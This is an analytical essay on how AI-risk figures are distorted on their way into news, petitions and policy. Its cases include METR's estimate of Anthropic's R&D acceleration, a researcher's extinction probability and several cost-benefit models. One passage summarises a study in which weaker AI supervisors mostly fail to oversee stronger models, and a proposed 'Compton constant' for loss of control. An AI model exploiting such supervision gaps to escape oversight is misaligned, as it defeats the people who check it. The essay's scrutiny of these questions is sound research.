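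A reader who sees only "not yet by a factor of 2" can't tell an estimate of 1.97 from one of 1.2. The phrase is literally correct for 1.97, but the difference matters when the threshold is 2. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) that METR had concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

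On the same day, METR published the assessment that Lifland and colleagues later used. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. Most of them judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

### What METR computed and what it judged

The main published calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Brinsa reports a ratio of 1.9 between the two rates, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about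 equally well. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the ratio falls to 1.4, below the interval for the main figure, when METR includes models from other companies.

| Figure | What it describes | How METR got it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, relative to earlier growth | Computed |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same, under other assumptions about task difficulty | Computed |
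| 1.4 | The same, with other companies' models included | Computed |
| About 2 | Overall rate of improvement at well-specified tasks | Judged by most of the team |
| 1.3 to 3 | Values of that rate that would not have surprised the team | Judged |
| About 80% | AI's share of the current acceleration | Judged |
| About 12 | How much faster staff think AI makes them at their own work | Informal staff polls |

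METR computed the range of 1.5 to 2.8 from the noise in the scores, whereas the range of 1.3 to 3 covers what the team would have found unsurprising. METR attached no probability to the second range, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, labels it "CI", for confidence interval.

The choice of models also affects the result. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The jump might not happen again, so this reading implies slower progress from now on. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make the later growth look more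 impressive than it was.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but the 80% credited to AI is a subjective estimate. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

### Twelve times faster at work, twice as fast overall

The staff figure comes from emoji polls on Slack. Brinsa writes that METR treated it as very loose evidence. The figure describes people's own work, but much of AI development is waiting for training runs and experiments that AI can't speed up.

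Both numbers can still be right. Cotra, who took no part in the assessment, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to go twice as fast. Better models come partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times allowing for doubt about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Cotra then uses a simple economic model in which the speed of discovering better methods is proportional to √(labour × computing power for experiments). With the same computing power, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

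Cotra says this "lines up surprisingly well" with the staff's 12, but calls the 10 very uncertain. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure, so almost any answer from the staff would have matched something in METR's range. The same reasoning would give a labour factor of about 2 to 3 if overall progress were 1.3 times as fast, and about 16 to 25 if it were 3 times as fast, even before allowing for discoveries running out.

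Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone more than double researchers' output in all of Kwa's models. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Like the 12 and the 10, this figure applies to researchers, so it isn't directly comparable with a threshold for the whole company's progress.

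### What outsiders can check

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra says Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

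An outsider can therefore dispute the 1.9, as dprkay did, but has to take the 80% on trust. Because of the redactions, "about twice as fast" is best read as the opinion of a well-informed team, supported by a public calculation that on its own is consistent with anything from 1.1 to 2.9. That isn't a reason to dismiss METR's judgement, since its staff saw far more than the public did and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

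Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on both kinds of number. Cotra thinks it has, and in November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Treating the interval around 1.9 as a probability distribution gives roughly a 40% chance that the benchmark ratio is above 2. The threshold also refers to Anthropic's *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much, so the relevant ratio is lower if METR's comparison period was a slow one. By Lifland and colleagues' conversion of the 80%, AI alone has raised the rate only to about 1.7 times the old one. That is enough if the policy requires progress to double mainly because of AI, but not if AI must account for the whole doubling.

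## How numbers lose their basis on the way into policy

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and the Associated Press (AP) ran a story about it the same day. Most people who hear of an estimate like this one get it from a news story, a petition or an official report, often several steps from its source. We can compare the wording at each step to see where someone kept or left out a range, a condition or an author.

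### "Twice as quickly"

Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. These are tasks with clear criteria for success, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

The AP story by Chan and Huamani opens by stating that, according to an independent monitoring group, Anthropic is developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That sentence omits the limit to well-specified tasks, which appears later in the article along with most of METR's other caveats. Chan and Huamani explain that METR could be overstating the acceleration, because messier tasks may not have sped up or because Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. They mention the redactions and the disagreements within METR's team, and they report that METR is funded by donations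 and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. A reader who finishes the article has most of the information needed to judge the number.

People who read only a summary of the same story learn much less. The one-line description of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) begins "Anthropic is developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year" and then mentions the chief executive's calls to slow down. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* has the same line but names METR in the next sentence. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) is closer to AP's opening.

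Short pieces can keep a number's basis, so lack of space doesn't fully explain why it gets lost. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) is a two-minute read that separates the 1.9 METR computed from its judgment of "about twice", and gives a range for each. It also reports that METR's team amounted to 2.5 full-time people and that Anthropic could decline the team's requests. Lorica covers the main limitations in one paragraph, including METR's lack of unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems, and still calls the central finding significant.

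| Version | "About" or "around" | Well-specified tasks | Compared with | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Yes | Yes | March 2024 to October 2025 | Most of the team |
| Chan and Huamani | Yes | Later in the article | "A year ago" | METR |
| Scripps News, summary | Yes | No | "A year ago" | A monitoring group |
| KSL, summary | No | No | "Last year" | METR, in the next sentence |
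| ABC News, summary | No | No | "Last year" | A "group", in the headline only |
| EconoTimes | Yes | Yes | March 2024 to October 2025 | METR |

The news wording also changes what has doubled. "Developing its AI systems twice as quickly" could easily mean that Anthropic now takes half as long to produce a new model. METR estimated how fast the models' abilities improve, which a company could speed up without releasing models more often, by making each one a bigger advance. "A year ago" is also slightly wrong. METR dates the faster period from October 2025, so it had already begun a year before the story.

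Commentators changed other parts. Cotra described progress in capabilities generally, not just on well-specified tasks, and gave the comparison period as the previous twelve months. The subtitle of Cotra's post adds that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Cotra told readers at the top that the opinions were personal and that Cotra had not seen the unredacted report. Two weeks later, Newsroom America described the study as claiming that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. That credits AI with the whole doubling, whereas METR had guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. But this later version is more careful than AP's opening in one respect, because it says "might". The same sentence also calls the study heavily redacted.

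### From one researcher to "AI insiders"

The second number began as a post on X. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) quotes his estimate in full: "I personally think it is >10 per cent within the next decade."

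This is an elicited probability, though it didn't come from a formal elicitation. It is Hubinger's own view, has a lower limit but no upper limit, and covers the years to September 2036. He didn't explain in that sentence how he arrived at it.

The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) attributes the estimate to a single researcher and keeps the "more than", but omits the ten-year time frame. It also merges two of Hubinger's sentences. He had written that AI *could* kill everyone, and then gave a probability that it would. The headline could therefore be read as the chance that AI will become capable of killing all humans.

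In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) reported warnings by "Anthropic insiders" that AI could end humanity in the next decade. Several employees had spoken up, and one of them, Samuel Marks, thought extinction could happen in the next few years. But none of the other warnings Solender quotes contains a probability, and two of the deadlines are easy to confuse because Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036.

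Both blurs appear in Care2's petition *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, which is addressed to Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune and has more than 29,000 signatures. The 10% appears only in the title, without a named person, a time period or a source. The text opens with a warning from Anthropic researchers that AI could kill all of humanity by 2030. Readers will probably conclude that insiders think there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, a claim that appears in none of the posts quoted here.

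If the risk were 10% over ten years and constant from year to year, the chance by the end of 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^0.43, or about 4.4%, less than half the ten-year figure. Hubinger may not think the risk is constant, and his figure was "more than" 10%.

| | Hubinger | CBS News, headline | Care2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose estimate | His own | An Anthropic researcher's | "AI insiders" |
| Probability | More than 10% | More than 10% | 10% |
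| Period | The next decade | None | None in the title, "by 2030" in the text |

The petition's "10 percent" is lower than the original "more than 10%", and some insiders give much higher figures, such as the 50% and 70% that Klainerman collected. Attributing the estimate to "AI insiders" is a more serious problem than exaggeration, because a reader can't look up who they are, ask them for their reasons or find out what they meant. Care2 also points out that Anthropic's chief executive "did not deny" the warning, as if that were some kind of confirmation, but someone can decline to deny an estimate and still think it ten times too high.

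Lawmakers mostly left the number out of their responses, and nobody from Congress whom Solender or Reuters quotes gave a probability. Senator Mark Kelly said that Washington needed to wake up, Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of Congress, and Cruz referred to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". Solender lists other proposals, including Representative Ted Lieu's bill for a compulsory "kill switch", a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI, and a new select committee. Lawmakers were responding to the fear of people inside the company, and the size of the estimate hardly seems to have mattered. It should matter when choosing between these proposals, because a kill switch might be worth requiring at a risk far too small to justify a pause.

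Some politicians dismissed the warnings just as quickly. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility. We can learn little about whether a prediction is well founded from how extreme it is, and the lawmaker apparently hadn't asked what this one was based on. The lawmaker did support a select committee so that its members could learn about the issue.

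### Task lengths in official reports

METR's time horizons have spread further than either of these numbers. ErnestScribbler quotes a description of METR's chart as "the most important chart in the world". METR warns on its results page that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) also cautions that the tasks come from a loosely defined population, so different reasonable extrapolations could produce quite different trends.

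The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by a panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious than most news stories were. Its summary states that AI agents can "reliably" complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Half an hour is close to METR's 80% horizon for the best systems of late 2025. The headlines used the best 50% horizon at the time, which was nearly five hours, or about ten times as long. The panel also limited its claim to some programming tasks. But the sentence omits the success rate, and "reliably" overstates the performance of a system that fails one time in five.

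The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) has its own version of the trend, based on cybersecurity tasks. It found that the length of the tasks models can complete unassisted doubles roughly every eight months, and explained that length means the time a human expert would need. The Guardian reported that the performance of some models was doubling every eight months, which is a different claim. Suppose a system's 50% horizon doubles from one hour to two. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as Claude Opus 4.6's does, its success rate at one-hour tasks rises from 50% to about 60%. Its performance has doubled if we count hours of human work, but someone who gives it one-hour tasks will see only a modest improvement.

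The doubling time can change too. According to Newsroom America, METR's original chart showed the length of tasks doubling every four months. The original paper's main estimate was about seven months, and four months is closer to the faster pace of the most recent years. Newsroom America also wrote of tasks that models "could successfully complete" without mentioning the 50% success rate that defines the horizon.

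Even so, that article's headline includes an important caveat, that AI's gains "continue on verifiable tasks but lag on judgment". METR had tested AI systems on tasks that require judgement and reported that they did badly, which gave reporters a result to write about. A caveat backed by a finding probably has a better chance of reaching readers than a warning about a method's limits.

### "Half of AI researchers"

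An older claim, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI, comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts. In March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote a New York Times essay with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, calling on world leaders to respond. They wrote that over 700 leading academics and researchers were asked about AI risk and half gave a 10% or greater chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In a talk that month, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin used a shorter version, that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct because they can't control AI.

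"Half" could come from either of two results in the survey. One is the 48% who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome. The other, which matches the wording of the talk, is a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment caused by loss of control. AI Impacts asked only some respondents that question. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in April 2023 that about 160 people had answered it, so the half who gave 10% or more were about 80 people. Another group answered the same question without the reference to loss of control. Their median was 5%, but the 10% figure became the famous one.

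The essay preserved more than the talk did. It gave the year, the approximate number of respondents and the alternative to extinction, so a reader could find the survey. It misdescribed the respondents, who had published conference papers and often had no connection to the leading companies. The phrase "half of those surveyed" also leaves out the roughly five in six people who didn't reply.

The survey was then compared to boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it think there is a 10% chance it will crash. The comparison shows why a 10% risk of death is intolerable. But aircraft engineers could base their 10% on tests and thousands of past flights, while the AI researchers had nothing comparable. Most of the researchers were also not building the AI systems in question.

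AI Impacts itself later published a more careful version. The summary of its 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, states that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Reporting this range, which covers the different versions of the question, takes only a few more words than writing "half".

### Why the qualifiers disappear

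Scientists drop qualifiers too, and often they are right to. In the 1970s, Bruno Latour spent about two years observing a laboratory at the Salk Institute. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), he and Steve Woolgar sorted scientists' statements into five types, ranging from conjectures to facts so familiar that nobody bothers to state them. In between are claims with *modalities*, phrases such as "this group reported that" or "the evidence suggests that". A claim becomes a fact as other scientists repeat it with fewer and fewer modalities. For example, scientists now write that DNA is a double helix without adding "probably" or attributing the claim to Watson and Crick.

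Writers are justified in dropping a claim's qualifiers once other laboratories have repeated the experiment or built something that would fail if the claim were false. No such work took place on 5 November between METR's judgement and ABC News' summary of it. The summary presented the judgement as an established fact within hours, with no new evidence.

The same thing can happen over years in scientific journals. In a 2009 BMJ paper, the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced every citation he could find for the belief that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle cells produce β-amyloid and are injured by it. β-amyloid is a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease. He found 242 papers and 675 citations that addressed the belief. Few of the papers had any data. Of the citations to the original data, 94% went to four papers that supported the belief, and 6% to six papers that weakened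 or contradicted it. Some papers cited hypotheses as if they were established facts. Greenberg found the same citation practices in successful applications for public research funding.

Greenberg uses the term *amplification* for the spread of a belief through papers with no data of their own. News agencies produce it by design. ABC News, KSL and Scripps News agreed about Anthropic's progress because all three carried the same AP story about one METR report.

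Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University (2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the studies they described and the resulting news stories. A third of the releases made stronger claims about cause and effect than the studies supported. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. This is a correlation, and some studies might lead press officers and reporters to exaggerate independently. Still, it suggests that much of the exaggeration happens before a reporter is involved. Anthropic's public report in August said "not yet by a factor of 2", but the company itself had left out the doubt expressed in its private version, which made the public statement more reassuring. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

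The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offers an explanation based on how close people are to the production of a number. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he studied how engineers, military officers and critics thought about the accuracy of nuclear missiles, which nobody could test on the routes they would fly in a war. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions had gone into them. Opponents of the missiles and people committed to rival weapons also doubted the figures. The most certain were the people in between, who used the figures and were committed to the missile programme but had no part in producing them. MacKenzie called this the *certainty trough* because uncertainty, plotted against distance from the source, is lowest in the middle.

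The AI numbers fit this pattern only in part. METR's staff were divided about their own estimate, and summaries stated it without qualification. But the people who wrote those summaries had no obvious commitment to METR's conclusion, and a lack of space and time seems a simpler explanation for why they left out the doubts. Care2 fits the pattern better, since it was using the 10% to argue for a law. The people who produce an estimate are also not always the most doubtful about it. Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who interviewed climate modellers, argued in 2005 that modellers can become too attached to their own models to see weaknesses that other scientists see. Hubinger produced his own estimate and stated it without visible hesitation, although "more than 10%" covers a wide range.

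### Three in a million

In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb wondered whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, starting a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. People now attach a probability of three in a million to this fear. The number comes from a 1959 interview that Arthur Compton, who had led the project's laboratory in Chicago, gave to the novelist Pearl Buck. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation put it slightly lower.

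Three in a million began as the highest risk that Compton would accept, but people have since quoted it as the risk he calculated. It isn't clear that he calculated one. Compton gives no number in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956). He recalls deciding with Robert Oppenheimer that the bombs must never be built unless the physicists could firmly conclude that they would not ignite the air or the sea.

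The calculation that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up in 1946 doesn't contain a probability either. They compared the energy that fusion would release in hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were larger at every temperature, so their answer was "no", with a margin. To get a probability from it, someone would have to estimate how likely the calculation was to be wrong, and the published record contains no such estimate. The three physicists did acknowledge that it could be wrong, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory.

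A figure as low as three in a million would have been hard to defend. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would stay almost inert. An error of that size would not necessarily have mattered in the separate calculation about the atmosphere, but it shows that experts on nuclear reactions could overlook an important reaction.

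In 1975, the physicist H. C. Dudley revived Compton's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Hans Bethe, who had checked the problem in 1942, replied that ignition had never been possible and that probabilities were irrelevant. Bethe was almost certainly right that the air could not have ignited, but he left no room for error in the calculation itself, and the 1946 report had not claimed that much certainty.

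The number has since appeared in discussions of AI. In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a very powerful AI. He put it at more than 90% if companies race to build AI that matches or exceeds people. The Guardian's report on his proposal gave Compton's figure as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of three in a million.

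Unlike Compton's figure, Tegmark's comes from a paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had language models play four games in which a weaker AI tries to supervise a stronger one. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess and calculated how often the best arrangement of supervisors would succeed against an AI 400 points stronger. In chess, a player with that advantage should score about 91%.

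| Game | Supervision succeeds | Supervision fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |

The failure rates are modelled estimates based on real games. They are useful evidence that supervising a stronger AI is difficult, but they don't amount to a 90% chance of losing control of the world. They range from about half to about nine tenths depending on the game, and they assume a gap of 400 points. The games also leave out most of what companies and governments could do, such as refusing to use an AI that they can't supervise. Tegmark is using his own judgement when he extends the results from the games to the world, and the word "constant" makes that judgement sound like a property of nature.

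His proposal is better than its name. He wants companies to work out a percentage and show how they got it, instead of just saying they feel confident. Other people could then check the assumptions and propose different ones, as they can with the four games.

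## What happens when an estimate enters a cost-benefit calculation

A government that has a percentage for a risk still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. In a cost-benefit analysis, the benefit of a safety policy is

benefit = probability of the disaster × fraction of the risk removed × loss

and the policy is worth adopting if the benefit exceeds the cost.

Suppose a disaster would kill all 340 million Americans, and officials value each life at $13 million. The loss would be $4,420 trillion. If a policy costs $10 billion and removes 1% of the risk, it breaks even when the probability of the disaster is $10 billion/(0.01 × $4,420 trillion), or about 0.023%.

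The loss is roughly 140 times what the US economy produces in a year, so nobody could pay that much to prevent it. The figure makes sense only as a way of adding up small changes in risk. Economists estimate the *value of a statistical life* from what people pay for slightly safer products, or from the extra wages they want for slightly more dangerous jobs. At the break-even point, the policy costs each American about $29 and lowers their chance of dying by about 2.3 in a million. That reduction is worth $29 if the value of a statistical life is $13 million.

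### Why the answer depends on the 1%

Most published estimates of the risk from AI are far above 0.023%. For several of them, the table gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify spending $10 billion. It treats each estimate as the chance that everyone dies, although some also cover other catastrophes.

| Estimate | Probability | Smallest reduction that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% | 0.005% of the risk |
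| Tournament's AI experts | 3% | 0.008% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.06% |
| Sceptics in the follow-up | 0.12% | 0.2% |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | Removing all of it is not enough |

If the policy removes 1% of the risk, everyone in the table except Thorstad should support it. If it removes only 0.01%, the break-even probability rises to 2.3%, and the experts should still support it but the superforecasters should oppose it. So the fraction removed matters at least as much as the probability, but surveys rarely cover it. A policy could also increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect restrictions on AI development would.

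The break-even probability also depends on when the deaths would occur, because economists usually discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they come. If all the deaths occurred in 2100, a discount rate of 3% a year would raise the break-even probability to about 0.2%, and a rate of 7% would raise it to about 3.4%, just above the tournament experts' median.

### How the highest values set the average

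Suppose an official thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and the policy is equally likely to remove 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the risk. Each input varies by a factor of 100, but the benefit varies by a factor of 10,000, from $0.4 billion to $4.4 trillion. The middle values give $44 billion, while the average over all nine combinations is about $600 billion, 81% of which comes from the highest combination.

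Froolow's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a contest run by a charitable funder, applies a similar analysis to the probability itself. Froolow asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps to catastrophe, much like Carlsmith's but assuming that someone builds human-level AI. A computer picked an answer at random for each step, possibly from different people, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Froolow's headline estimate was 1.6%, much lower than the 18.7% from multiplying the average answers for each step.

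Much of this fall comes from the choice of average. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 products, while their ordinary mean is about 9.6%. The highest 5% of the products contribute at least 2.5 of the 9.6 percentage points, and the lower half contribute at most about 1.5. If the steps are independent, sampling alone can't lower the ordinary mean, because the mean of the products equals the product of the means.

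A cost-benefit calculation should use the ordinary mean of the probabilities, as a reader showed with a bet. You win if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but you don't know which. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and the ordinary mean is 25%. At that chance, a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds would give a 9% chance, and you would wrongly turn the bet down.

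Another reader objected to mixing different people's answers. Suppose Aida gives every step 10% and Bjorn gives every step 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn, which average 47%. If a computer instead picks one of their answers at random for each step, the average falls to 2.6%. This treats Aida's optimism about one step as unrelated to her optimism about the next, when both probably come from the same view of AI. Froolow called this the strongest argument against the method and recalculated the result with each respondent's answers kept together.

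| Answers to the six steps | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed among respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Putting 1.6% into the formula instead of 17.3% therefore understates the benefit by a factor of about 11, even though both figures come from the same 42 people's answers. Froolow's more lasting point is that an average can hide the difference between a world where the risk is small and one where it is enormous.

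### Two published calculations

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US government should spend up to $400 billion over a decade on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, even if it cares only about Americans. They take their risk estimates for the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant.

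They then assume that the spending would lower the risk over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, out of a world population of under nine billion, so the reduction in risk would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

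This last calculation doesn't use the 1.85%, which only makes the 0.1 points look modest, at about a twentieth of the total risk. Shulman and Thornley say they don't have room for a full defence of the 0.1. Instead, they ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge that the spending would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This explains what the number means but isn't evidence for it. If the true figure were one in 2,000, the benefit would be $323 billion and the spending would fail their test. They do choose cautious values elsewhere. With the reduction they consider more likely, 0.5 points, a life valued at $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

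They also argue for pandemic spending without forecasting an unprecedented event. Pandemics as damaging as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, and by one estimate COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their proposed pandemic measures cost. The reduction of 0.2 percentage points is still a judgement, but the frequency and cost of pandemics are based on past events.

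The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, looks for the best amount to spend. In his model, a selfish society should go on spending until

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *s* is the share of income it spends on reducing the risk, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. A life worth $10 million and consumption of $56,000 a year make *v* about 180. With a risk of 1% and an *η* of 0.01, which Jones describes only as plausible, the right side is 1.8%.

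Jones's full model gives a much higher figure, 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, if half of a 1% risk can be removed and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that half. He then drew the uncertain inputs at random 10 million times. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, but in 33.1% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. When he raised the upper limit on the risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

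| Input | Shulman and Thornley | Jones | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a life | $7 million to $11.8 million | $5 million to $15 million | Mostly data on wages and purchases |
| Risk | 1.85% a decade | 0% to 2%, once | Judgement |
| Effect of spending | 0.1 or 0.5 points | Anything from none to nearly all of the risk | Assumed |
| Discount rate | 3% or 7% a year | 1% a year | Official rules; assumed |
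| Cost | $400 billion | What the model solves for | Budgets and rough ceilings |

With the other inputs at their central values, optimal spending in Jones's model is zero if the risk is below about 0.24%. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the probability of a somewhat different catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Entering 0.08% as the risk in the model gives optimal spending of zero, while entering 1% gives nearly 16% of GDP.

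Jones told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly how much spending is right, only that it is far more than is spent now. The article also reports the model runs in which the right amount was zero. DT Next describes his probabilities of extinction as "estimates, or guesstimates". Readers of either account can tell that the 8.1% depends on Jones's assumptions.

### The Stern Review's 0.1%

The 2006 Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, rejected counting people's welfare for less just because they will live later. But its discount rate for harm to future generations allowed for the possibility that those people will never exist. The review assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which compounds to 9.5% over a century.

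In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman describes how the number was used ten years later. The Global Priorities Project wrote in a report that the review had "suggested" a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. A large-print quotation in the same report called this an "estimate" and added that, if it was correct, a typical person was over five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. The Atlantic based an article on the comparison.

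Geier (2016) wrote in Fortune's *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die* that the review's authors "believe there is a 0.1% chance" of extinction in any given year. Slashdot's *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely* later changed both the source and the causes, presenting the 0.1% as the Global Challenges Foundation's estimate of the risk from climate change or an accidental nuclear war.

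After a critic on Tumblr checked the review, the Global Priorities Project published a correction and The Atlantic rewrote its article. The magazine explained in a note that the number was an assumption in an economic model, but misstated it as a ".01 chance", which is ten times too high. An undated copy of Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* still reports the car-crash comparison as something the Global Challenges Foundation "estimates".

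The mistake about the 0.1% affects more than attribution, because a chance of extinction that is cautious in the Stern Review is incautious in a calculation about preventing extinction. A higher chance of extinction weakens the Stern Review's case for protecting future people from climate change, since they are less likely to exist, but strengthens the case for spending to prevent extinction.

### The 2008 Oxford survey

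In July 2008, the organisers of an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks informally surveyed participants for their best guesses about the chances of disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report medians of 5% for extinction caused by superintelligent AI, 2% for extinction caused by an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for extinction caused by a natural one. They advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some of those may have meant zero, and their text doesn't give the number of respondents.

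In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used the two pandemic figures in one of three models of the risk. They wrote that the survey "directly measures the quantity that we are interested in", the probability of extinction from bioweapons, and then that its estimates were probably subjective and unreliable. The second description is right, because the survey measured only the participants' opinions. One of the other models used a risk assessment of laboratory research, and the other used statistics on past wars and terrorist attacks. Both also relied on guesses about how often a disaster would lead to extinction.

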